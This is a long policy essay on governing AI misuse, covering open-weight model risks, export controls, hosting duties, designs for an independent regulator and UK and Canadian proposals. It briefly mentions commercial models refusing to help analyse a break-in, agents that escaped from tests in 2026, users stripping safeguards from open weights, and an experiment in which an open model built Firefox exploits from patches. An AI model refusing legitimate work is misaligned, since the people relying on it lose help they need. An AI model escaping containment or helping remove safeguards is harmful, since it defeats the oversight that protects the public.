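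The comparison with drug approval is even weaker for misuse. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who mostly take the medicine as directed, whereas a model's safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, and who change their methods and share what they learn. A model that passed every test might therefore fail a month later even if nobody had altered it. An authority would need to keep testing after approval and be able to suspend a licence at short notice, which is roughly the power that Lutnick improvised.

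Drug reviews are also slow compared with AI development. The FDA's median time for a standard application was 10.1 months in 2018. That was much faster than in the late 1980s, but researchers suspect that some of the gain came from accepting weaker evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in early May 2026 and began previewing GPT-5.6 in late June. After a ten-month review, a model would be several generations out of date when it reached the market, and defenders would have gone without it in the meantime.

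Prescription drugs may be a better analogy. Regulators allow anyone to buy aspirin, but patients need a doctor's approval for morphine, and the doctor needs a licence. Fable and Mythos already work somewhat like this, with a guarded version for the public and a stronger one for vetted users. But in medicine, the law sets which drugs need a prescription and who may write one. Anthropic made the equivalent decisions itself until 12 June, when the Commerce Department took them over without publishing any criteria.

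A statute could set those criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, whoever held the power to decide. It would work best for models that stay on a company's servers, because the developer can switch off access to them. Fable became unavailable within hours of Lutnick's letter, but a letter could not have removed a model that people had already downloaded.

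## Misuse of models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve its filters after an attack, or recall the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could also serve weapons research. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

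After the Hugging Face break-in, members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

### How long a restriction on closed models lasts

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

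Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity in October, according to Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

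In its own hacking tests of GLM-5.2 a few months earlier, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Other evidence suggests that open models are further behind than they look. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, which may explain the difference.

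Restricting only closed models delays the spread of a new hacking ability by about half a year. Anthropic limited its Mythos preview to selected organisations in April, and six months later GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 165 for Mythos. The delay could be longer if a developer shares a model with defenders well before its public release.

The delay fully protects only people who can prepare before it ends. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open one matches it in July. A bank that repairs its systems by April is safe, but a hospital that needs a full year is exposed for six months. If the lag shrinks to four months, the hospital is exposed for eight. The delay gives almost no protection against scam letters and fake intimate images, because open models can already produce both.

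### Models from beyond the border

Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese companies, so an American or British regulator has little power over what they publish, but it can test their models afterwards. CAISI, the U.S. government's testing centre, could not have made Z.ai delay the release of GLM-5.2 until it had test results. It found that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

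A government can put a foreign developer on a trade blacklist. In June 2026 an American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a policy in October that relied on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

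Blacklisting might not have achieved much anyway. The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips, but it doesn't stop people in the United States from using a model they have already downloaded.

### Licence terms and hosting sites

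A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that most developers do not. Only 21.2 per cent of the models had a usage policy that the researchers could find in the documentation or licence, and 61.4 per cent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website for its Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the sample, but neither the models' licences nor their description pages mention it.

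Courts may not enforce existing terms. American judges are generally sceptical of terms that users could reach through a link but never had to accept. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights because copyright requires a human author. Chae and colleagues propose writing a licence specifically for AI models that includes the usage policy, and requiring people to acknowledge safety information before downloading.

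This would make the contract stronger, but the developer would still have no practical way to detect a breach. A software company with lawyers and a reputation to protect would probably comply, but a fraudster who already ignores the criminal law would agree to the terms and then break them.

Hosting sites know which files they distribute. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts remove, delist or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. A legal duty to do so would work best for specialised models. If someone adapts an image generator to produce sexual pictures of a particular actress, they usually say so in its name or description so that people looking for it can find it. The host can then remove it without guessing at anyone's intent. A general model like GLM-5.3 has no such label, and most people who download it have ordinary reasons.

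Users can also move to another host. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to depict real people, and users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. A duty on all large hosts would close that route. Determined users could still turn to small foreign sites and file-sharing networks, but fewer people would come across the models by chance. That could prevent a good deal of image abuse, which often takes little planning, but it would do much less to stop a professional hacking group.

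### A heavier test before release

Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so there is a good argument for requiring more evidence before releasing them than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A UK parliamentary committee has called for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases. Examiners would need to test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and estimate what it could do after further training by others. Training data deserves attention too, because filtering it is one of the few precautions that might still work after release, as Stability AI's experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests.

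A developer could also run the model on its own servers for six months, observe how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that those months reveal a serious danger. The danger would cause $5 billion of harm if the weights were public, but $500 million if the developer could still switch the model off. In millions of dollars, waiting saves on average

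0.02 × (5,000 − 500) = 90

In this invented example, a six-month wait for the weights is worthwhile if it costs users less than the $90 million it is expected to save. If there is a two-thirds chance that a foreign developer would publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the expected saving falls to $30 million. A national test is therefore most useful for a model well ahead of every other open one, and does little for a model that only matches what people can already download from China.

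*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes US Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, which would forbid the release of an advanced model until the government approved it. Depending on where officials set the threshold, such a law could require Amazon to submit a successor to Ergo for examination, but Moonshot, which is based in China, could still publish the next Kimi without approval.

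### Control of computing power

Chips give the United States some influence over foreign developers. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rules are meant to limit China's use of those chips to train models (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026).

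Earlier export controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they did not keep Kimi more than about three months behind. Stricter rules might lengthen the lag and give defenders more time, but they would not affect models that are already public.

Running a model takes far less computing than training one. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. A cloud company would struggle to identify a criminal from a bill that small. Criminals may eventually not need a cloud company. August 2025 research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year or less.

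### Checks at the point of harm

Other defences work regardless of which model an offender used, because they protect the target or control something the offender still needs. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can compare the order with the genetic sequences of known threats and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but an offender can look for one that doesn't, so a legal duty on all of them would be a considerable improvement. The screening software also needs updating as AI improves. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could help dangerous sequences escape detection, and suppliers of the software then fixed most of the weakness.

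Banks can likewise guard against fraud by checking that the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and by holding back an unusual payment while they ask about it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse people who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Each firm therefore saves money by stopping scams, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The rule does not cover international transfers, so fraudsters can ask for those instead.

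Open models have made slow software repairs more dangerous. Software developers often publish a fix before it reaches everyone's computer, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human help. In an offline experiment, it produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A web page containing one of these attacks could have stolen files from a Firefox user who visited it. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

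The experiment supports releasing security patches faster, which would help against every attacker. Faster releases would help less with old routers and hospital equipment, whose owners may never install the patches.

No comparable check exists for fake intimate images. The offender needs only a photograph and a computer, and a platform can act only once someone posts the result. For this kind of misuse, developers' choices before release and the rules on hosting sites matter more.

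### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open weights have good evidence that outsiders can use the weights to scrutinise models. AISI's staff need access to weights for some of their own safety research. AISI also notes that ordinary users can keep their data on their own machines and rely on a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. In July, an open model helped Hugging Face's staff analyse the break-in after commercial models had refused.

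Relying on a few gatekeepers is also dangerous. When the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable in June, Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to the model within hours. A company running an open model on its own servers would have been able to keep using it.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox developer Mozilla, adds an argument about competition. In September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. The report also describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on a phone without a signal. These are persuasive examples of what openness makes possible, but neither requires a model that can attack a company network, so a more demanding test for only the most capable models would not affect them.

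Publishing a model's weights may not spread power widely. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out that people may be unable to use an open model if they lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it.

Some American supporters also want to compete with China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A Chinese model does lead in Raschka's figures, but replacing it with an American one would not obviously reduce misuse, because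 people can strip the safeguards from either.

The critics' central premise, that publication is irreversible, is correct, but the amount of harm that will follow can only be forecast, and both sides have done so confidently. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos' weights. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos, and little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release.

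Software companies disclosed so many critical flaws later that month that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert also accepted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs.

The disclosures do not settle the argument, because they are flaws that somebody, often a defender, found and reported, and they do not show how many attackers used an open model. The Firefox experiment is firmer evidence, but only of what GLM-5.3 can do. Ament's colleagues at Epoch expect such attacks to increase as open models improve, which is plausible but still a prediction. The month without a visible disaster that Lambert points to is also weak evidence, because a serious intrusion can go unnoticed for longer, and the next open model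 will probably be better at hacking.

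## How an independent AI regulator could be set up

If hosting sites had to remove abusive models, or developers had to test weights before publishing them, somebody would have to write the detailed rules and check that companies followed them. An independent regulator could do this. Such a regulator is a public body with legal powers over an industry, and neither the industry nor ministers direct its decisions in individual cases. Britain already has independent regulators for broadcasting, aviation and financial services.

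The public bodies that now examine AI models are independent in only some respects. The EU's AI Office can compel developers to answer its questions, but it is part of the European Commission, which politicians lead. AISI, the British testing institute, reaches its own technical conclusions, but it needs developers' consent to test their models and is part of a government department. A regulator needs to be independent of companies, independent of ministers, and free to form its own judgements, and the law has to secure each of these separately.

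### Independence from the companies

A regulator funded by the industry it oversees can still be independent if the companies cannot bargain over how much they pay. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration charges companies for reviewing their medicines and negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews them, which gives the companies a say in how fast the agency works. A statute can avoid this by using a fixed formula to set the levy.

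The formula for charging developers matters because the industry has so few large companies. Suppose that a regulator costs £100 million a year and charges each developer 1 per cent of its British sales, which total £10 billion. If a developer with £4 billion of those sales withdraws from Britain, the regulator loses £40 million and perhaps a third of its staff, and the staff know this in advance. If the statute fixes the budget instead of the rate, the remaining developers pay about 1.67 per cent and the regulator keeps its full budget.

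Staff are harder to insulate. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, chair of the public research-funding agency ARIA. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asks whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions). At an AI regulator the answer would surely be yes, because almost every decision would affect the chair's other employer or one of its competitors.

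A statute can forbid the regulator's staff to own shares in AI developers and make them wait before joining one. But AI companies are the main employers of people with the skills a regulator needs, so specialists may never apply if they would face two idle years after leaving. American federal law strikes a compromise by permanently barring former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on personally, while leaving them free to take most other jobs.

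A regulator also depends on companies if it knows only what they choose to tell it. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a company that ignores Ofcom's formal demand for information commits an offence, and Ofcom can make the company name a senior manager who may also face prosecution. AISI has no comparable powers, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

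### Independence from ministers

Ministers can influence a regulator by choosing who runs it. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair. The authority was then investigating the cloud computing market, in which Amazon is one of the largest suppliers. Gurr may have acted properly, but future chairs will know that the government could push them out too.

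The usual protections for the head of a regulator are a fixed term, a parliamentary vote on the appointment, and a short list of grounds for dismissal, such as serious misconduct, that a court can review. Governments can get round these by abolishing the job. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in 2012, which ended the commissioner's six-year term almost three years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that ending the term early was unlawful. Britain has no such court above Parliament, so a government with a majority could do the same to an AI regulator, though it would at least have to pass a law in public.

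Limits on ministers' power to direct the regulator are more delicate, because ministers have a legitimate interest in what it does and, unlike its head, can be removed by voters. A common solution is to let ministers set general priorities in public but forbid them to say which company to investigate or what to conclude. The Online Safety Act gives ministers somewhat more power than this, since they can direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for reasons such as national security. A ban on case-by-case direction would take away ministers' power to make decisions like the American export order against one developer that took Fable offline in June.

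### Independence in judgement

Even with a secure budget and a chair willing to challenge companies, a regulator could repeat the companies' views if its staff can't run tests themselves. They would have no way to tell whether the experiments in a developer's report on its own safeguards were sound or just made the safeguards look good.

AISI shows that a government can build this capacity. The AI minister told Parliament that it has more than a hundred technical specialists, who were testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting strong recruits despite paying less than the private sector. Some of those recruits presumably join for access to unreleased models, which a regulator on bad terms with developers could lose.

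The law that sets up the regulator can help it acquire expertise by exempting technical posts from civil service pay scales, guaranteeing a budget for computing, and letting it hire outside evaluators who declare their contracts with developers. To regulate misuse, the regulator would also need people who understand criminals. A virologist can judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a weapon, but a former bank investigator is more likely to notice that nobody reads a company's fraud alerts at weekends.

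### Four designs

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing regulators with a coordinator** | Each regulator, for its own sector | Each regulator, or a shared team | Often nobody | Misuse that falls between sectors |
| **Testing institute with legal powers** | The institute or ministers | The institute | The institute | It would police companies whose trust its research needs |
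| **New regulator with a separate institute** | The regulator, within limits set by Parliament | The institute | The regulator | Cost, and delay in passing evidence across |
| **Licensed private certifiers** | Certifiers, to meet goals set by government | Certifiers | Government; a certifier can only withdraw a certificate | Developers can shop for a lenient certifier |

Britain's current approach is closest to **existing regulators with a coordinator**. In 2023 the government asked regulators to apply five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, under the laws they already enforced. Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes debates, records a member of the House of Lords arguing in June that these principles need a basis in statute and that businesses need officers responsible for AI.

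This design works well for deployers. The financial regulator understands mortgage lenders, so it is the obvious body to examine a mortgage lender's chatbot. The design works badly when a fraudster uses a general chatbot to write to a bank's customers. The financial regulator oversees the bank, Ofcom oversees platforms, and the Information Commissioner oversees personal data, but none of them is mainly concerned with the developer's fraud controls. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates this work. A coordinator that could only call meetings would change little, but it might change a lot if it could assign each case to a lead regulator and lend that regulator engineers.

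The quickest alternative is probably to give a **testing institute legal powers**, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already exists. Parliament would first have to establish it in law, because ministers can currently change its remit without legislation. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

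An institute that can punish developers may learn less from them. A developer's engineers might now tell AISI informally about a weakness they can't explain, but would call a lawyer first if the same staff could fine the company. AISI would also be partly investigating itself if it had tested a model, missed a flaw and later had to investigate the damage.

Aviation deals with this by separating the two jobs. In Britain the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines, while a separate body investigates accidents without assigning blame, so that crews will talk to it. A **new regulator with a separate institute** would do the same. Its statute would have to specify when the institute must hand evidence to the regulator. Companies would be as guarded as before if the institute passed on everything, but the regulator would need its own laboratory if it received nothing. A reasonable rule would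 require the institute to report evidence of serious continuing danger or of a false statement to the authorities, and let it keep other research exchanges confidential.

### Private certifiers

The fourth design gives most of the work to **licensed private certifiers**. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm, and license private companies with methods for achieving them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. The companies would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

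Hadfield and Clark's main argument is that governments cannot hire enough experts or revise rules fast enough to keep up with AI, whereas private regulators can pay market salaries and would profit from new methods. The argument is strongest where outcomes are easy to measure, but misuse is hard to measure. Nobody knows, for example, how many scam letters a given chatbot wrote last year, so a government might be unable to tell whether a private regulator was effective or just lucky.

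A certifier that depends on its clients for income may also be tempted to pass them all. Suppose that it has *n* clients who each pay the same fee *F*. Failing one of them costs it *F*, because the client goes elsewhere. Passing a bad client costs nothing unless government finds out, with probability *p*, and withdraws a licence worth *nF*. Strictness pays only if

*p* × *nF* > *F*, or *p* > 1/*n*

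A chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough to keep a certifier with twenty clients honest. With two clients the chance must exceed 50 per cent, and with one client no chance is high enough. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so certifiers for those models would have few clients and be the hardest to keep honest. Government could fix this by assigning certifiers to developers and paying the certifiers from a levy, but this would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

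Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could choose to meet the standards of a government-authorised private body. In return, it would gain protection from civil claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, and a developer that stopped complying would lose it.

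This exchange looks better for victims of fraud than for victims of violence. Fraud victims can rarely sue a developer successfully, so a safeguard that somebody has checked helps them more than the right to sue. The families in Tumbler Ridge, however, have a claim they can take to court. If OpenAI had been certified under Ball's plan, the families would have had to prove gross negligence or worse, and a jury might well hesitate to find that when staff had discussed the decision and leaders had made it under a written policy.

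The offer also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A company that expects to pay out £1 million a year over misuse will decline if certification costs £3 million. Ball's plan would attract more developers after a few large verdicts than it would today.

### What two parliamentary committees propose

Two committees of the British Parliament called for new legislation within ten weeks of each other in 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reported on 14 September after ten evidence sessions. It recommended an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. The report's chapter on remedies also covers prior approval for high-risk activities, due diligence and transparency.

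The committee's most important idea for misuse is that responsibility should fall on "those who are best able" to prevent harm. It thinks large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on both developers and deployers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

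The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or thresholds for risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release
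5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. poor arrangements for liability and redress
10. poor protection for whistleblowers

The business committee makes recommendations on each gap and says five approaches may be needed together. These are targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and international cooperation leading to a convention on AI safety. The new offences would probably add least, since fraud and hacking are already crimes. The duty to prevent harm would add most, because developers can see the requests made to their models but are not currently required to check them.

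Of the powers listed, the power to halt deployment is also the one that most needs to be held by an independent body. AISI can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but as the business committee observes, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

The human rights committee focuses on people whom AI systems misjudge, watch or humiliate, including women and girls in fake sexual images, while the business committee focuses on the most capable models, the agents that escaped from tests in 2026, and open weights. A regulator built only around the human rights committee's concerns might have no one who could test a model's hacking ability, while one built only around the business committee's might treat nudification apps as outside its remit.

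They also seem to differ over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, wants a single regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The business committee says that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. The two positions are compatible if Parliament or ministers set the general level of risk and the regulator decides whether a company has exceeded it. An unelected regulator would be making political choices if it did both, and it would not be independent if ministers did both.

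### The government's answer

Ministers have neither committed to a regulator nor ruled one out. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. In the same statement he described weeks of work with developers and the American government to keep AISI's access to unreleased models, which confirms how much AISI relies on them.

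The formal reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November, when campaigners wrote to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Committees normally allow two months, so a reply to the business committee would not be due until January.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out four "guardrails" on 30 November, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the guardrails as a basis for international agreement and announces a cabinet committee on AI, but does not mention a regulator. Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, welcomed the principles, which he said echoed the committee's report. He also objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an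 evaluator's evidence, and asked whether developers would accept such checks, according to a transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham replied that he had been talking to developers directly and that some were worried about the pace of development.

A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed legislation. He argued that a legal duty to have models tested before release would be counterproductive because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is set up. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

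Reynolds' position is hard to reconcile with a clause his own government proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Smith describes it, the clause would let ministers order developers to test their models. Perhaps Reynolds objects only to a duty that covers every release. But a discretionary power could alarm developers more than a general rule, because they cannot predict when ministers will use it.

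### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government has gone further with Bill C-34, which would enact a Digital Safety Act and, in a separate statute, create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the justice minister tabled an assessment of its effect on constitutional rights, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

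The online harms bill that lapsed in January 2025 proposed a commission of the same name. That commission could have held hearings, sent inspectors and ordered services to comply, with administrative penalties of up to 6 per cent of global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever was higher.

The assessment of C-34 is a useful guide to the limits on any such body. Canada's Charter of Rights protects people against unreasonable searches, so a law that lets officials intrude on private information must go no further than reasonably necessary. A commission would have trouble justifying a demand for every conversation on a chatbot to find a few criminals, but it could much more easily defend a demand for the records of named accounts.

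The Charter also affects the size of fines. A penalty out of proportion to what regulation requires counts as punishment, which gives the accused the rights of someone charged with a crime, including a hearing before an independent and impartial adjudicator. Legislators who want fines large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions therefore have to show that the amount serves to secure compliance. This is easier if the fine is tied to the company's turnover or to the money it saved by breaking the rule.

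The Charter also protects expression, which the courts interpret as any activity that conveys meaning, except violence and threats of violence. An order forbidding a chatbot to discuss a subject would be much more vulnerable to a Charter challenge than one requiring a company to detect accounts that send thousands of scam letters. The government that wrote the bill also wrote this assessment and states that it is not a legal opinion, so the courts may decide differently.

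### One case from report to fine

A hypothetical case shows what a regulator would need. A bank discovers that 6,000 of its customers have lost £5.4 million, an average of £900 each, to emails that imitate its fraud department. Police seize a suspect's laptop and find that a well-known chatbot wrote the emails. The country has a new regulator and a separate testing institute, and the chatbot's developer has a worldwide turnover of £2 billion.

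| Day | Step | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank and the police report the fraud | Permission to share customer data and evidence with the regulator |
| 3 | The regulator demands the developer's records | Power to make a company keep and hand over records, with a judge's approval for private conversations |
| 20 | The institute tests the chatbot | Right to test without consent, and immunity for the testers |
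| 40 | The regulator issues a temporary order | Emergency power to require a safeguard, with a time limit |
| 61 | It issues a final order | A statutory duty on developers to prevent large-scale misuse, and power to enforce it |
| 130 | A tribunal decides the appeal | Right of appeal to a body that can suspend or change the order |
| 160 | The regulator fines the developer | Power to fine for breach of the duty, up to a maximum |

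The report on day 1 depends on luck, because without the laptop the bank would know about the fraud but not which developer to name. The regulator could make such reports more likely by requiring developers to report large-scale fraud that they find on their own systems, but this only produces reports from companies that look for it.

Forty accounts wrote 2 million letters. The developer's software flagged 31 of the accounts, and its staff closed nine. Seven of the nine users were back within a week. The regulator learned all this from account histories and staff logs, before asking a judge for permission to read any conversations.

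The institute then opens accounts and behaves like the fraudsters. Without legal immunity, its staff might be breaking the developer's usage policy and perhaps the law on hacking. They find that the chatbot will write a convincing bank letter 90 per cent of the time, which proves little, since banks need such letters too. The time taken to close an account that requests thousands of letters is more telling. The median is 11 days for this developer and two for a competitor.

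The temporary order requires the developer to close such accounts within 48 hours. Under the ordinary procedure, the company has three weeks to reply to the provisional findings, and the letters would keep going out in the meantime. Because an emergency power is easy to abuse, the order lapses after 28 days unless the regulator completes the case or a judge extends it.

The developer appeals against the final order, arguing that it would shut out marketing agencies that work for real banks. The tribunal agrees in part and exempts customers whose connection to a bank the developer has verified. The statute has to define how closely a tribunal may review the regulator's decisions. Under the Online Safety Act, judges mainly consider whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally. A full rehearing would protect companies better against technical mistakes, but it would take longer and let the side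 with more experts argue the whole case twice.

The regulator can impose a fine only because the duty to prevent large-scale misuse already applied when the fraud took place. If the order had created that duty, the company would owe nothing for what it did before day 40. The developer had saved £3 million by leaving the review team short of staff. The regulator puts the chance of catching such a breach at 20 per cent, so it sets the fine at

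£3 million ÷ 0.20 = £15 million

which is well below a statutory maximum of 5 per cent of turnover, or £100 million. The money goes to the treasury, so that the regulator has no financial reason to impose fines.

None of it goes to the 6,000 customers. If they sent the money by ordinary bank transfer within Britain, their banks would have had to reimburse most of them and would now bear the loss. For the banks to recover that loss from the developer, the regulator would also need the power to order compensation and a way to divide the blame between a company that wrote the letters too readily and banks that let the payments through.

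## The case for and against an independent AI regulator

A regulator like the one in the bank fraud example would take years to build, so its supporters have to show more than that chatbots help fraudsters. Their case needs five premises:

1. Misuse of AI harms people who never agreed to a developer's terms.
2. Developers' interests differ from those people's interests.
3. Courts and existing agencies leave real gaps.
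4. A body independent of companies and ministers would judge the risks better than developers do.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

Someone could accept premises 1 to 3, which describe a problem, but prefer another remedy, such as compulsory insurance. A reader who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 33 per cent sure that all of them are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That figure is probably too low, because the premises support each other. For example, the larger the gaps in the law, the more good a regulator could do by filling them.

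Politicians have taken firm positions on both sides. In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That December, more than a hundred British parliamentarians backed a call organised by the campaign group Control AI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

### Harm to people outside the contract

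People who open a ChatGPT account accept OpenAI's terms and get something in return, but a pensioner who receives a scam email written with ChatGPT never agreed to anything and can't take their custom elsewhere. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, and demand ransoms. According to Byrne's transcript, Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the increase may be due to organisations getting better at noticing AI.

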